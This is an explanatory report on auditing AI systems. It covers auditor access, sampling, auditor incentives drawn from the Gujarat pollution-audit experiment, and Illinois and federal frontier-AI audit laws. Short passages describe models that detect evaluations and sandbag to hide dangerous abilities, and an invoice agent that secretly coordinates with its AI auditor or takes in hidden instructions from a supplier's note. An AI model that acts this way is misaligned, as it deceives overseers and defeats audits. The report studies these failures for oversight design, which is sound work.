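### What each kind of access adds

An auditor with query-only access can only send a system inputs and read its outputs. Companies resist giving more access because they want to protect trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues compared what auditors gain from seeing inside a model with what they gain from more queries or more computing power. In each of three tasks, a small neural network called a probe stood in for the auditor. The researchers varied the probe's size, the number of queries it received, and how many of the audited model's hidden layers (the intermediate calculations between input and output) it could see.

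In the fairness task, the probe estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for this. When the probe was reasonably large, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

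The results were very different in the manipulation task, where a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to another, similar input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it rated a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe given only the final predictions scored about 0.50 no matter how many queries it made. Access to the model's raw score and all its hidden layers raised the average to roughly 0.7.

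In the third task, the probe had to detect whether a language model was lying. The task used four models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. More data could partly make up for less access.

| What the probe could see | Score with 100 transcripts | Score with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, each further layer added 0.01 or less. But these scores are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on, where a prompt told the model to deceive. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new kinds, and extra training transcripts often lowered the score on new kinds slightly. An auditor who validates a lie detector on one kind of deception therefore can't assume it will catch others.

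These were simulations, and two of the three used very small models, so the figures won't transfer directly to commercial audits. The results still suggest that auditors should request the access or data their question requires. Our insurer's auditors mostly need many queries to compare refusal rates by age. They need a view inside the system, or the insurer's own logs for comparison, to find out whether the developer gives them the same answers as it gives the insurer.

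Access to staff and documents can reveal things no query would, such as the target that managers allegedly set at UnitedHealth. Goyal and colleagues did not test this kind of access. A company can choose which documents to show, so Brundage and colleagues suggest random samples of logs and protected channels for whistleblowers. To protect secrets, auditors can work on the company's premises or on devices the company monitors.

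An auditor with access also needs to know some of the right answers. The researchers trained the probes on examples whose true answers they knew. *The Verification Tax* proves that an auditor without any right answers cannot, in general, tell whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence can produce exactly the same outputs as one that is right half the time. Asking a second model to judge the outputs has the same limitation.

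### How many decisions to examine

Suppose a system gets a share f of its decisions wrong, and an auditor who reads a wrong decision recognises the error with probability s. Each decision the auditor reads then has a probability of fs of being an error that the auditor finds. If the auditor reads n decisions at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − fs)ⁿ

| Error rate (f) | Chance of recognising an error (s) | Decisions read (n) | Chance of finding at least one error |
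|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 300 | 95% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 300 | 45% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 1,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 300 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 30,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 150,000 | 95% |

Auditors can find common errors quickly if they can recognise them. Reading 300 of our insurer's claims would take 150 hours. To find a fault that affects one claim in 10,000, they would need 15,000 hours, which is about a year of full-time work for nine people. If they recognised the fault only a fifth of the time, they would have to read more claims than the insurer receives in a year.

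A clean sample is also weaker evidence when the auditor fails to recognise some errors. If an auditor who recognises every error finds none in 300 claims, the error rate is probably below 1%. If the auditor recognises only one error in five, the same result is consistent with an error rate of almost 5%. The PCAOB warns that auditors can examine every item and still fail to notice what is wrong. If the insurer's 100,000 claims contained ten rare errors and the auditors read every claim with the same one-in-five chance of recognising each error, there would still be an 11% chance that they recognised none.

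In practice, s depends on the type of error. In a test of AI-drafted hospital discharge notes, described in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, five of six physicians removed an invented procedure and only the least experienced left it in, which gives an s of about 0.83, although from a single error. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The missing physiotherapist's report is an omission, and *For the record* adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

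The auditor may also mistake a correct decision for an error, which the formula ignores. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a study in which AI models and people extracted the same hospital quality measures. In nearly half of their disagreements, the AI was right and the person was wrong. If an auditor had counted every disagreement as an AI error, the AI's apparent error rate would have nearly doubled.

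Auditors can find rare errors sooner by looking where they expect them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if 5% of items would fail an audit, 14 random audits give a 50% chance of finding a failure, and 90 give a 99% chance. When failure rates are low, it advises auditors to follow signs of risk instead of sampling at random. In the simulations in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), auditors who chose each new test based on earlier results found far more failures than auditors with a fixed plan. Systems often passed the fixed audits because those audits were weak, and a reader could easily have mistaken a pass for proof of robustness. A targeted search can't show how common errors are overall, so the insurer's auditors would want a random sample as well.

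Sampling reduces the work of checking because auditors read hundreds of decisions instead of 100,000. But they still have to recognise the errors in the decisions they read. For the refused rehabilitation stays, the chance that they recognise an error, s, is close to zero, so a larger sample will hardly help.

### When the audited system is not the one in use

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, even if the model stays the same, because the developer can change its instructions, filters or tools. They propose that each conclusion come with a list of the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one changes. Once or twice a year, auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as governance. They would also carry out extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and use software to monitor the system's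 behaviour continuously. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

An outside auditor can sometimes test whether a company still runs the model it claims to run. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calculates how many queries this takes. If the company has replaced the model completely, the auditor's chance of a wrong verdict falls exponentially as the number of queries rises. Partial replacement is harder to detect. If the company diverts only 1% of queries to a cheaper model, rather than 10%, the auditor needs about ten times as many queries when the two models are easy to tell apart, and about a hundred times as many when they are not.

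The model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Goyal and colleagues cite research finding that large language models can often detect when they are being evaluated. A model might then behave better than usual, or deliberately perform badly to hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer can cause a similar problem by training the model on the auditor's test questions. In all these cases the auditor measures how the system behaves in tests rather than in normal use, and a larger sample doesn't correct this. Brundage and colleagues recommend secret test questions, realistic conditions and, at AAL-2 and above, examining the model's internals for signs of sandbagging.

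Our insurer's auditors have an easier option, since they can sample decisions the system has already made about real patients, when there was no audit for it to detect. Auditors of a frontier model can't rely on past decisions to find its most dangerous abilities, because they need to find those before anyone uses them.

### When AI carries out the audit

An AI tool could read 30,000 claims far more cheaply than people could, but s is zero for any blind spot it shares with the audited system.

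In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's AI shares components with the audited system, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades becomes the overall grade. An audit by a regulator's appointee would therefore score 0 if the auditor used the audited company's own model and relied on the system's account of itself.

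The paper illustrates the scheme with an AI agent that checks a company's invoices, and considers four problems that the agent might miss or help to hide. A supplier's note could contain hidden instructions to the agent, someone could submit a duplicate invoice with a different payee, an employee could rewrite the log, and the agent could secretly coordinate with the agent auditing it. The table gives the modelled chance that an audit finds and reports a problem the invoice-checking agent missed.

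| Who audits, and with what | Hidden instructions | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different models and a rule-based checker, tamper-proof records | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
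| External firm, different models and a rule-based checker, tamper-proof records | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |

These figures come from a mathematical model with assumed inputs, not from an experiment. For example, the 5.9% assumes that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the audited agent, and that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. Other plausible values give anything from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 77.3% falls to 45.8% if the different AI models share more faults than assumed. The comparison between the second and third rows is more useful than any single figure because it suggests that an outside firm may add little if it uses the same AI as the company it audits, though an internal team still has weaker reasons to report what it finds.

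Adding more AI auditors helps less than one might expect. If the mistakes of n auditors have a correlation of ρ, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that together they are worth only

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent auditors. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand are worth fewer than two. They cite a measurement in which nine AI judges from seven model families amounted to about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were rating text, so auditors might do better or worse.

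An AI auditor can also fail by accepting what it reads as true. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain in which six AI agents handled steps such as manufacture, inspection and freight. Arslan either inserted a defect at one of the first five steps or inserted none. Each agent reported whether it had detected a problem and where the problem appeared to begin. An AI auditor from a different developer then tried to identify the faulty step from these reports. Arslan ran the experiment with two sets of agents, one using GPT-4.1 Mini and the other Claude Haiku 4.5.

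The auditor mostly relayed what the agents had told it. In 7,996 defect-free runs where no agent had raised an alarm, it made no accusations. But when an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of runs with the GPT agents and 62.6% with the Claude agents. When there was a real defect and none of the GPT agents had named the right step, the auditor identified that step only 4.1% of the time, while random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. When the auditor was given the original documents from the same runs, it was right 60.3% of the time.

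Arslan then deleted one clause from the reports, the agent's statement of where it suspected the problem began.

| Agents in the chain | Had an agent named the right step? | Auditor's accuracy with the clause | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

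Removing the clause helped when the agents were wrong and hurt when they were right. By these figures, with either set of agents, removing it helps overall if the agents fail to name the right step in more than about a quarter of cases. The benefit appeared again when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did the auditing, and in a second simulation about software development, where removing the clause did no clear harm. Arslan set out to test a different hypothesis, about shared responsibility in longer chains, and found no support for it. The test of removing the clause was exploratory, but its result is more convincing because it was repeated.

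Arslan's main auditor came from a different developer than the agents, which Ghanem and Al-Bander would consider an advantage, but it still repeated the agents' mistakes because their conclusions were in the evidence. If our insurer's auditors use an AI tool, they should choose one from another model family and give it the medical file without the system's recommendation or the physician's reasons. They could also test the tool with planted claims, as the insurer could test its physician, and count false alarms as well as misses. This would let them measure s for lapsed policies, though not for rehabilitation stays.

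## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

An auditor who finds mistakes at our insurer still has to report them, and the insurer pays for the audit. Suppose the auditor charges $500,000 a year, keeps $100,000 of that as profit, and expects to keep the insurer as a client for five more years. If a critical report would lead the insurer to hire someone else, the auditor would lose $500,000 in future profits by writing one, but would lose nothing by writing a lenient report unless somebody found out.

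### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent its findings to the plant and the state regulator.

The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed members with relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify each team every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed an inaccurate report could lose its certificate, and its reports on other plants could become void.

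In practice, the system produced little useful information. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to act on and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

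The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

The researchers chose an auditor at random for each of the 233 plants. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

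Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors reported as just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that were just under the limit when repeated | 19% | 14% |

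"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors under the old system apparently chose figures that would pass without attracting attention. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, although the second row of the table shows that auditors were still inventing some results.

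Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more honestly when the researchers assigned it and the pool paid it. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. This is encouraging because, as Duflo and colleagues note, some psychologists have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests.

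Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest reductions. Those plants risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly, because the regulator reserved those penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. If the regulator had never punished anyone, the new system would probably have made reports more accurate without reducing pollution.

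The main limitation is that the researchers tested the four reforms only as a package, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the rechecks. Without rechecks, a plant could pay the auditor secretly. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, an assigned auditor may not do it. There is some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. Around 30% of plants filed no audit report, and the new system didn't change that.

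### Rechecking an AI audit

The experiment relied on a second team being able to measure the same chimney and get a meaningful answer. An auditor who cares only about money will report honestly when

gain from a lenient report < r × s × penalty

Here r is the chance of a recheck and s is the chance that the recheck reveals a false report. For the insurer's auditor, the gain is $500,000. If 20% of reports are rechecked, as in Gujarat, and the second auditor always recognises a false report, the penalty must exceed $2.5m. The second auditor might be this reliable for refusals based on lapsed policies, which anyone can check against payment records. If the second auditor recognises a false report only one time in five, the penalty must exceed $12.5m. For refused rehabilitation stays, s is close to zero, so no realistic penalty is large enough.

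Paying for accuracy is also difficult in these cases. If two physicians disagree about whether a patient needed three more weeks, the second opinion may be wrong. A bonus for matching it would reward auditors who are good at guessing what the rechecker will think.

A regulator could partly solve this problem by planting faults. In a theoretical paper mentioned by Duflo and colleagues, David Rahman suggests that an authority should sometimes change something at random and see whether the monitor reports it. In our example, the regulator could have the developer prepare a copy of the system that ignores physiotherapists' reports, and give it to the auditor. The regulator would know the right answer because it chose the fault, and no patient would be affected. But an auditor who catches planted faults might still miss faults that nobody has thought of.

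Random assignment and pooled pay remove the gain from leniency instead of raising the expected penalty. If the insurer can't dismiss the auditor, the $500,000 no longer depends on the auditor's findings. This helps even where nobody can recheck those findings. But an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of rechecks might do very little work. A regulator could at least check the effort, for example by asking to see the auditor's notes on ten randomly chosen claims.

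### The independence terms in two US measures

The two main US measures on AI audits concern developers of the most advanced models, so neither would apply to our insurer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the audit's results. The auditor must have relevant expertise and disclose the audit staff's conflicts of interest.

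The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, has almost the same terms for a yearly compliance audit. It would also require the very largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed private body, to assess whether they control catastrophic risks adequately. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported on October 1 that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled in Congress.

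| Gujarat's reform | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | No, the developer chooses | No, the developer chooses, but an IVO needs a licence |
| Flat fee from a central pool | No, the developer pays, but the fee can't depend on the result | The same for compliance audits; IVOs must also report their sources of funding |
| Unannounced rechecks of a random 20% | None in the audit provisions | None at random, but the government can order a new assessment to validate earlier findings |
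| Higher pay for accuracy | None | None, but an IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards |

Both measures forbid a developer from making the auditor's fee conditional on a good report, but neither prevents the developer from replacing a critical auditor the following year. In our example, the auditor's entire $500,000 gain from leniency would be legal under either measure, because it comes from future contracts rather than a conditional fee or an ownership stake.

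The bill's licensing rules go further than Illinois's, but they resemble what Gujarat had before the experiment. Gujarat certified its auditors, limited how long they could serve a client and threatened to remove them if they lied, yet the auditors still hid roughly two in three violations. The threat had little effect because hardly anyone remeasured the pollution. The federal government's power to order a new assessment could supply that check if officials use it often enough. But the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do the new assessment, so the original one could validate its own work.

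The July version of the federal proposal gives IVOs more reason to report bad news than the June version did. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft, would have required the government to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The July bill exempts an IVO that identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, if the failure happened because the developer didn't carry out that remedy. An IVO that suspects a danger can therefore protect its licence by reporting it. This incentive works best for failures that eventually become visible.

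The July bill also has IVOs send each assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, which gives the developer less opportunity to press for changes. It has the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry.

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects the law's requirements to considerably limit the number of qualified auditors developers can choose from in the short term. Traditional auditors may know too little about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or institutional independence.

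A shortage of auditors makes it harder for companies to shop around, but there are also few companies to audit. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, as saying that it focuses on a "handful of companies". An auditor with four equally large clients loses a quarter of its revenue when one leaves, whereas a Gujarat audit team with 15 plants would lose about 7%.

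Mandatory rotation is the most familiar remedy, and three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission unsuccessfully supported it for company auditors in 2002. Rotation limits how close an auditor can become to a client. But if the client picks the replacement, auditors still compete to seem easy to work with, as they did in Gujarat despite the three-year limit.

It might be better to appoint an auditor for a fixed term, such as three years, and let the developer dismiss it only with the regulator's consent. The auditor could then criticise the developer in the first two years without immediately risking its contract, though it might become more cautious as renewal approached. Banning renewal would remove that concern. The regulator could also require developers to disclose every auditor they had approached, which would reveal whether they had rejected several before finding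 one they liked. US listed companies already have to disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one.

### Paying auditors from a common fund

Pooled funding would address the conflict more directly. Every developer would pay into a fund, and a public body would choose the auditors and pay them from it. The closest US precedent is a proposal for credit ratings, which have the same conflict because the company issuing a bond usually pays for its rating. In 2010 the Senate passed an amendment by Al Franken under which a board would have assigned agencies to rate certain complex securities. The final law replaced the amendment with a study, and regulators never introduced the system.

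The money for auditing frontier AI developers would be fairly easy to raise. Latham & Watkins report that Illinois will charge large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering its law, and the state could add the cost of audits to this charge. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1m or more. The law requires audits only of developers with annual revenue above $500m, so $1m would be less than 0.2% of an audited developer's revenue.

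Choosing the auditors would be harder. A random draw works well when any certified team can measure the same pollutants, but one AI auditor may specialise in biological risks and another in cybersecurity. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer's systems work, and replacing them every year would waste that time. The public body could instead choose at random among auditors qualified for the job and keep each one for several years. Developers would probably object to sharing their secrets with an auditor they hadn't chosen. The rules could let them reject a candidate who has a specific conflict of interest, but not one who is merely known to be strict.

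The fund would also have to pay for enough of the auditors' time to do the work. In England, a central body appoints the auditors of most local authorities and sets their fees. This protects auditors from being dismissed for reporting bad news, but a shortage of auditors left hundreds of audits overdue by 2023.

### Who can sue the auditor

Liability could give auditors another reason to be honest, but courts have been reluctant to let outsiders sue them. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), an accounting firm certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was actually insolvent. The firm supplied 32 certified copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. One lender relied on the balance sheet, lost its money and sued. New York's highest court held that the accountants weren't liable to the lender for ordinary negligence, though they could be liable for fraud. Judge Benjamin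 Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

Britain's House of Lords reached a similar result in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in a company and alleged that the company's audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3m when it had made a loss. The court held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty as an investor, because a statutory audit was meant to help shareholders as a group oversee the company, not to guide people buying shares. Many US states are now somewhat more generous than *Ultramares* and allow claims from a limited group that the auditor knew would rely on its work.

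These cases concern people who read an audit and lost money. A hospital that bought an AI system because of a favourable audit might be in a similar position, but a patient at that hospital has probably never heard of the audit. Her claim might have a better chance if she was physically injured. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), an English appeal court held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger hurt when it crashed. Three years earlier, the House of Lords had refused cargo owners' claim against the inspector of a ship that sank, so the type of harm seems to matter.

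### Making auditors pay, or shielding them

Legal scholars call auditors gatekeepers when a company needs their approval to act. The case for making gatekeepers liable is that they are easier to deter than their clients. A developer might gain billions from releasing a dangerous model, while its auditor gains only a fee. A penalty too small to deter the developer could still lead the auditor to withhold approval.

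The case for shielding auditors from liability is that damages can be enormous compared with the fee. Suppose an auditor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being held liable for a $5bn catastrophe. If it could pay in full, its expected loss would be $5m, and it would have to charge more than that or refuse the work. An auditor with $2m in assets would expect to lose $2,000. Unlimited liability would therefore drive away wealthy firms while hardly affecting poor ones. This is a serious objection to unlimited liability because qualified auditors are already scarce.

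Under the June discussion draft, a licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over any loss resulting from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception was for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and the victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. If the IVO had acted consistently with its legal obligations and the government's guidelines, the law would treat it as innocent of wilful misconduct. The victim also couldn't demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

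The July bill keeps all of this and drops only a rule that victims must set out each element of their claim in detail when they first sue. That rule was an obstacle because victims would have had to describe the misconduct before seeing any of the IVO's records. The June wording referred to a "covered countermeasure administered to" the victim, a sign that its drafters had borrowed from a law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products.

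The shield is broader than the shortage of auditors seems to justify. It covers careless work as well as honest mistakes, even when the IVO could easily pay for the harm. If an IVO deliberately approved a dangerous model and a cyberattack then destroyed $2bn of property without injuring anyone, the owners couldn't sue the IVO. It could lose its licence, but the fines in that part of the bill apply only to developers. Vaccine makers' immunity comes with a public fund for people with serious injuries, but the bill's immunity provision creates no such fund.

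A cap on damages would be a reasonable compromise. In 2004 the law professor John Coffee proposed that company auditors should be strictly liable for their clients' fraud, but only up to a multiple of their fees. In our example, a cap of ten times the auditor's $500,000 fee would be $5m, which it could probably insure against. But if a lenient report had only a 5% chance of triggering that payment, the expected cost would be $250,000, half of what the auditor gains by keeping its client. If a public body also chose the auditor, the cap would be enough to give the auditor a financial reason to be honest, because it would no longer lose the contract over a critical report.

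## Laws that require outside audits of AI

An honest auditor still needs a standard to judge a developer against. A legislature can write that standard, let the developer write it, or set a general goal and let private bodies work out how to test for it. Illinois mostly lets developers write their own standards. The European Union writes the standard but often lets developers decide whether they meet it. The federal FRONTIER Act would take the third approach for the largest developers.

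### Private regulators with a public goal

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argue for private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would choose an outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious crashes for self-driving cars, and license private regulators able to achieve it. Every company in the industry would have to hire one of them. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients' results were poor.

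The main arguments for private regulation of AI are expertise and speed. A private regulator can pay AI engineers industry salaries, and it can replace a test as soon as new models make it too easy, while a government agency may need a year or more to change a rule.

The main argument against private regulators is that they can be captured, meaning that they come to serve the companies they oversee. Government agencies can be captured too, but a private regulator also depends on its clients' fees, as the auditors in Gujarat did. Hadfield and Clark expect the government to prevent this by monitoring outcomes. That could work for self-driving cars, since officials would soon notice if one regulator's clients had twice as many crashes as the others. It works badly for rare catastrophes, because if a lenient regulator let the yearly risk rise from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, there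 would still be a 90% chance that nothing happened in ten years.

### Disclosure without an audit

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and relies on disclosure. It applies most fully to companies with more than $500m in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy $1bn of property in one incident. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, is very similar.

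Neither law requires an outside audit, though advocates had pushed for one, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify what they say about it. They defend this as a way to gather evidence before legislating further, but they also say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI. Without auditors, the state depends heavily on whistleblowers and incident reports to learn that a company has broken its promises.

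### One audit under the Illinois law

New York City already requires bias audits of hiring tools, and the EU requires audits of the largest online platforms. Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers don't need a framework or an audit until January 1, 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions only the whistleblower rules and a registration statement as starting in 2027. But the statute sets no later date for incident reports or the reports that accompany new models, so these should also start in 2027.

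Suppose a developer has $2bn in revenue and a model above the computing threshold, which is the same as California's. In 2028 it hires an auditor, subject to the Act's limits on financial ties. The auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may forbid copying and restrict notes. The Act doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or test a model.

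The auditor then writes and signs a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the part of the Act on frameworks. The report must describe any material departures and the reasons for them, recommend improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the auditor's methods and the information they reviewed. The Act requires an audit every year but sets no deadline for finishing one.

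Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it has to describe and justify the redactions. It sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If they request access, they again get the report "with redactions", according to the Illinois General Assembly's text. A separate clause exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected the state to obtain one sometimes. But the audit provisions don't require the developer to hand it over. The attorney general might have to demand it in an investigation or lawsuit, without knowing what the redactions hide.

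The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. If it fails to have an audit, breaks its own framework or misleads the public about its compliance, the attorney general can seek up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1m or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might save as much as it paid in penalties. Skipping the audit would probably hurt its reputation more than its finances. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, though it leaves all other legal rights in place.

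### Following a framework and having a good one

Suppose the developer promises in its framework to test every new model on a set of hacking tasks, and to add safeguards before release if the model completes more than half of them. A model completes 45%, and the developer releases it without the safeguards. An auditor who checks compliance would confirm that the developer ran the test and respected its limit. An auditor who checks adequacy would also ask whether the tasks were hard enough, whether the testers tried seriously to bring out the model's abilities, and whether a model that completes 45% is already dangerous.

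Illinois requires mainly the first kind of audit. The framework must cover ten topics, including security against theft and risks from models the developer uses internally, but the Act doesn't set a level of safety for any of them. A developer can face a penalty for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one, so it has a reason to promise little. Changing the limit from 50% to 30% would make the model safer but create one more promise the developer could break. A developer can also loosen a promise later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

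However, researchers and journalists can read the framework and criticise it if it is weak. The part of the Act that auditors examine also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith. So if a developer says its safeguards stop nearly all attempts at misuse, the auditor has grounds to ask for evidence.

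Checking adequacy is more useful than checking compliance, but much harder. An auditor can use records to confirm that someone ran a test, but judging whether the limit was safe may be as difficult as judging the refused rehabilitation stay. An auditor who reports only on compliance can be confident and accurate without establishing whether the limit was safe, which is what matters most to the public.

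### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require both kinds of audit. Its sponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the broader Great American AI Act, the June draft that also proposed licensed IVOs.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER compliance audit | FRONTIER assessment by an IVO |
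|---|---|---|---|
| Which frontier developers | Revenue above $500m in the past year | Revenue above $50m and at least $1bn of AI spending over three years | Revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of AI spending over three years |
| Main question | Did the developer meet the Act's framework rules and follow its own framework? | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and the developer's practices adequate? |
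| How often | Yearly | Yearly | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Government access to the unredacted report | None expressly required | One clause requires it, but another provides only for a redacted copy | Yes |
| Largest penalty on the developer | $1m, then $3m per violation | $1m per violation per day | $1m per violation per day |

The largest developers would need both the compliance audit and the IVO. The compliance audit might also mean more than it does in Illinois, because the Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks.

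The IVO arrangement resembles Hadfield and Clark's proposal. A licence applicant would submit its own tests and methods, and the Commerce Department would decide whether they were adequate. The US House bill aims for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

A model could meet this goal without a safeguard that is well worth its cost. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50bn and an expected catastrophic loss of $10bn, and a $100m safeguard would halve the loss. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would buy the safeguard, because it would prevent $5bn of expected harm. But the bill's definition wouldn't require it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. As with Weil's punitive damages, the estimates could also vary so widely that an IVO could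 pass or fail the same model in good faith. The Commerce Department's minimum rules for assessments could reduce both problems.

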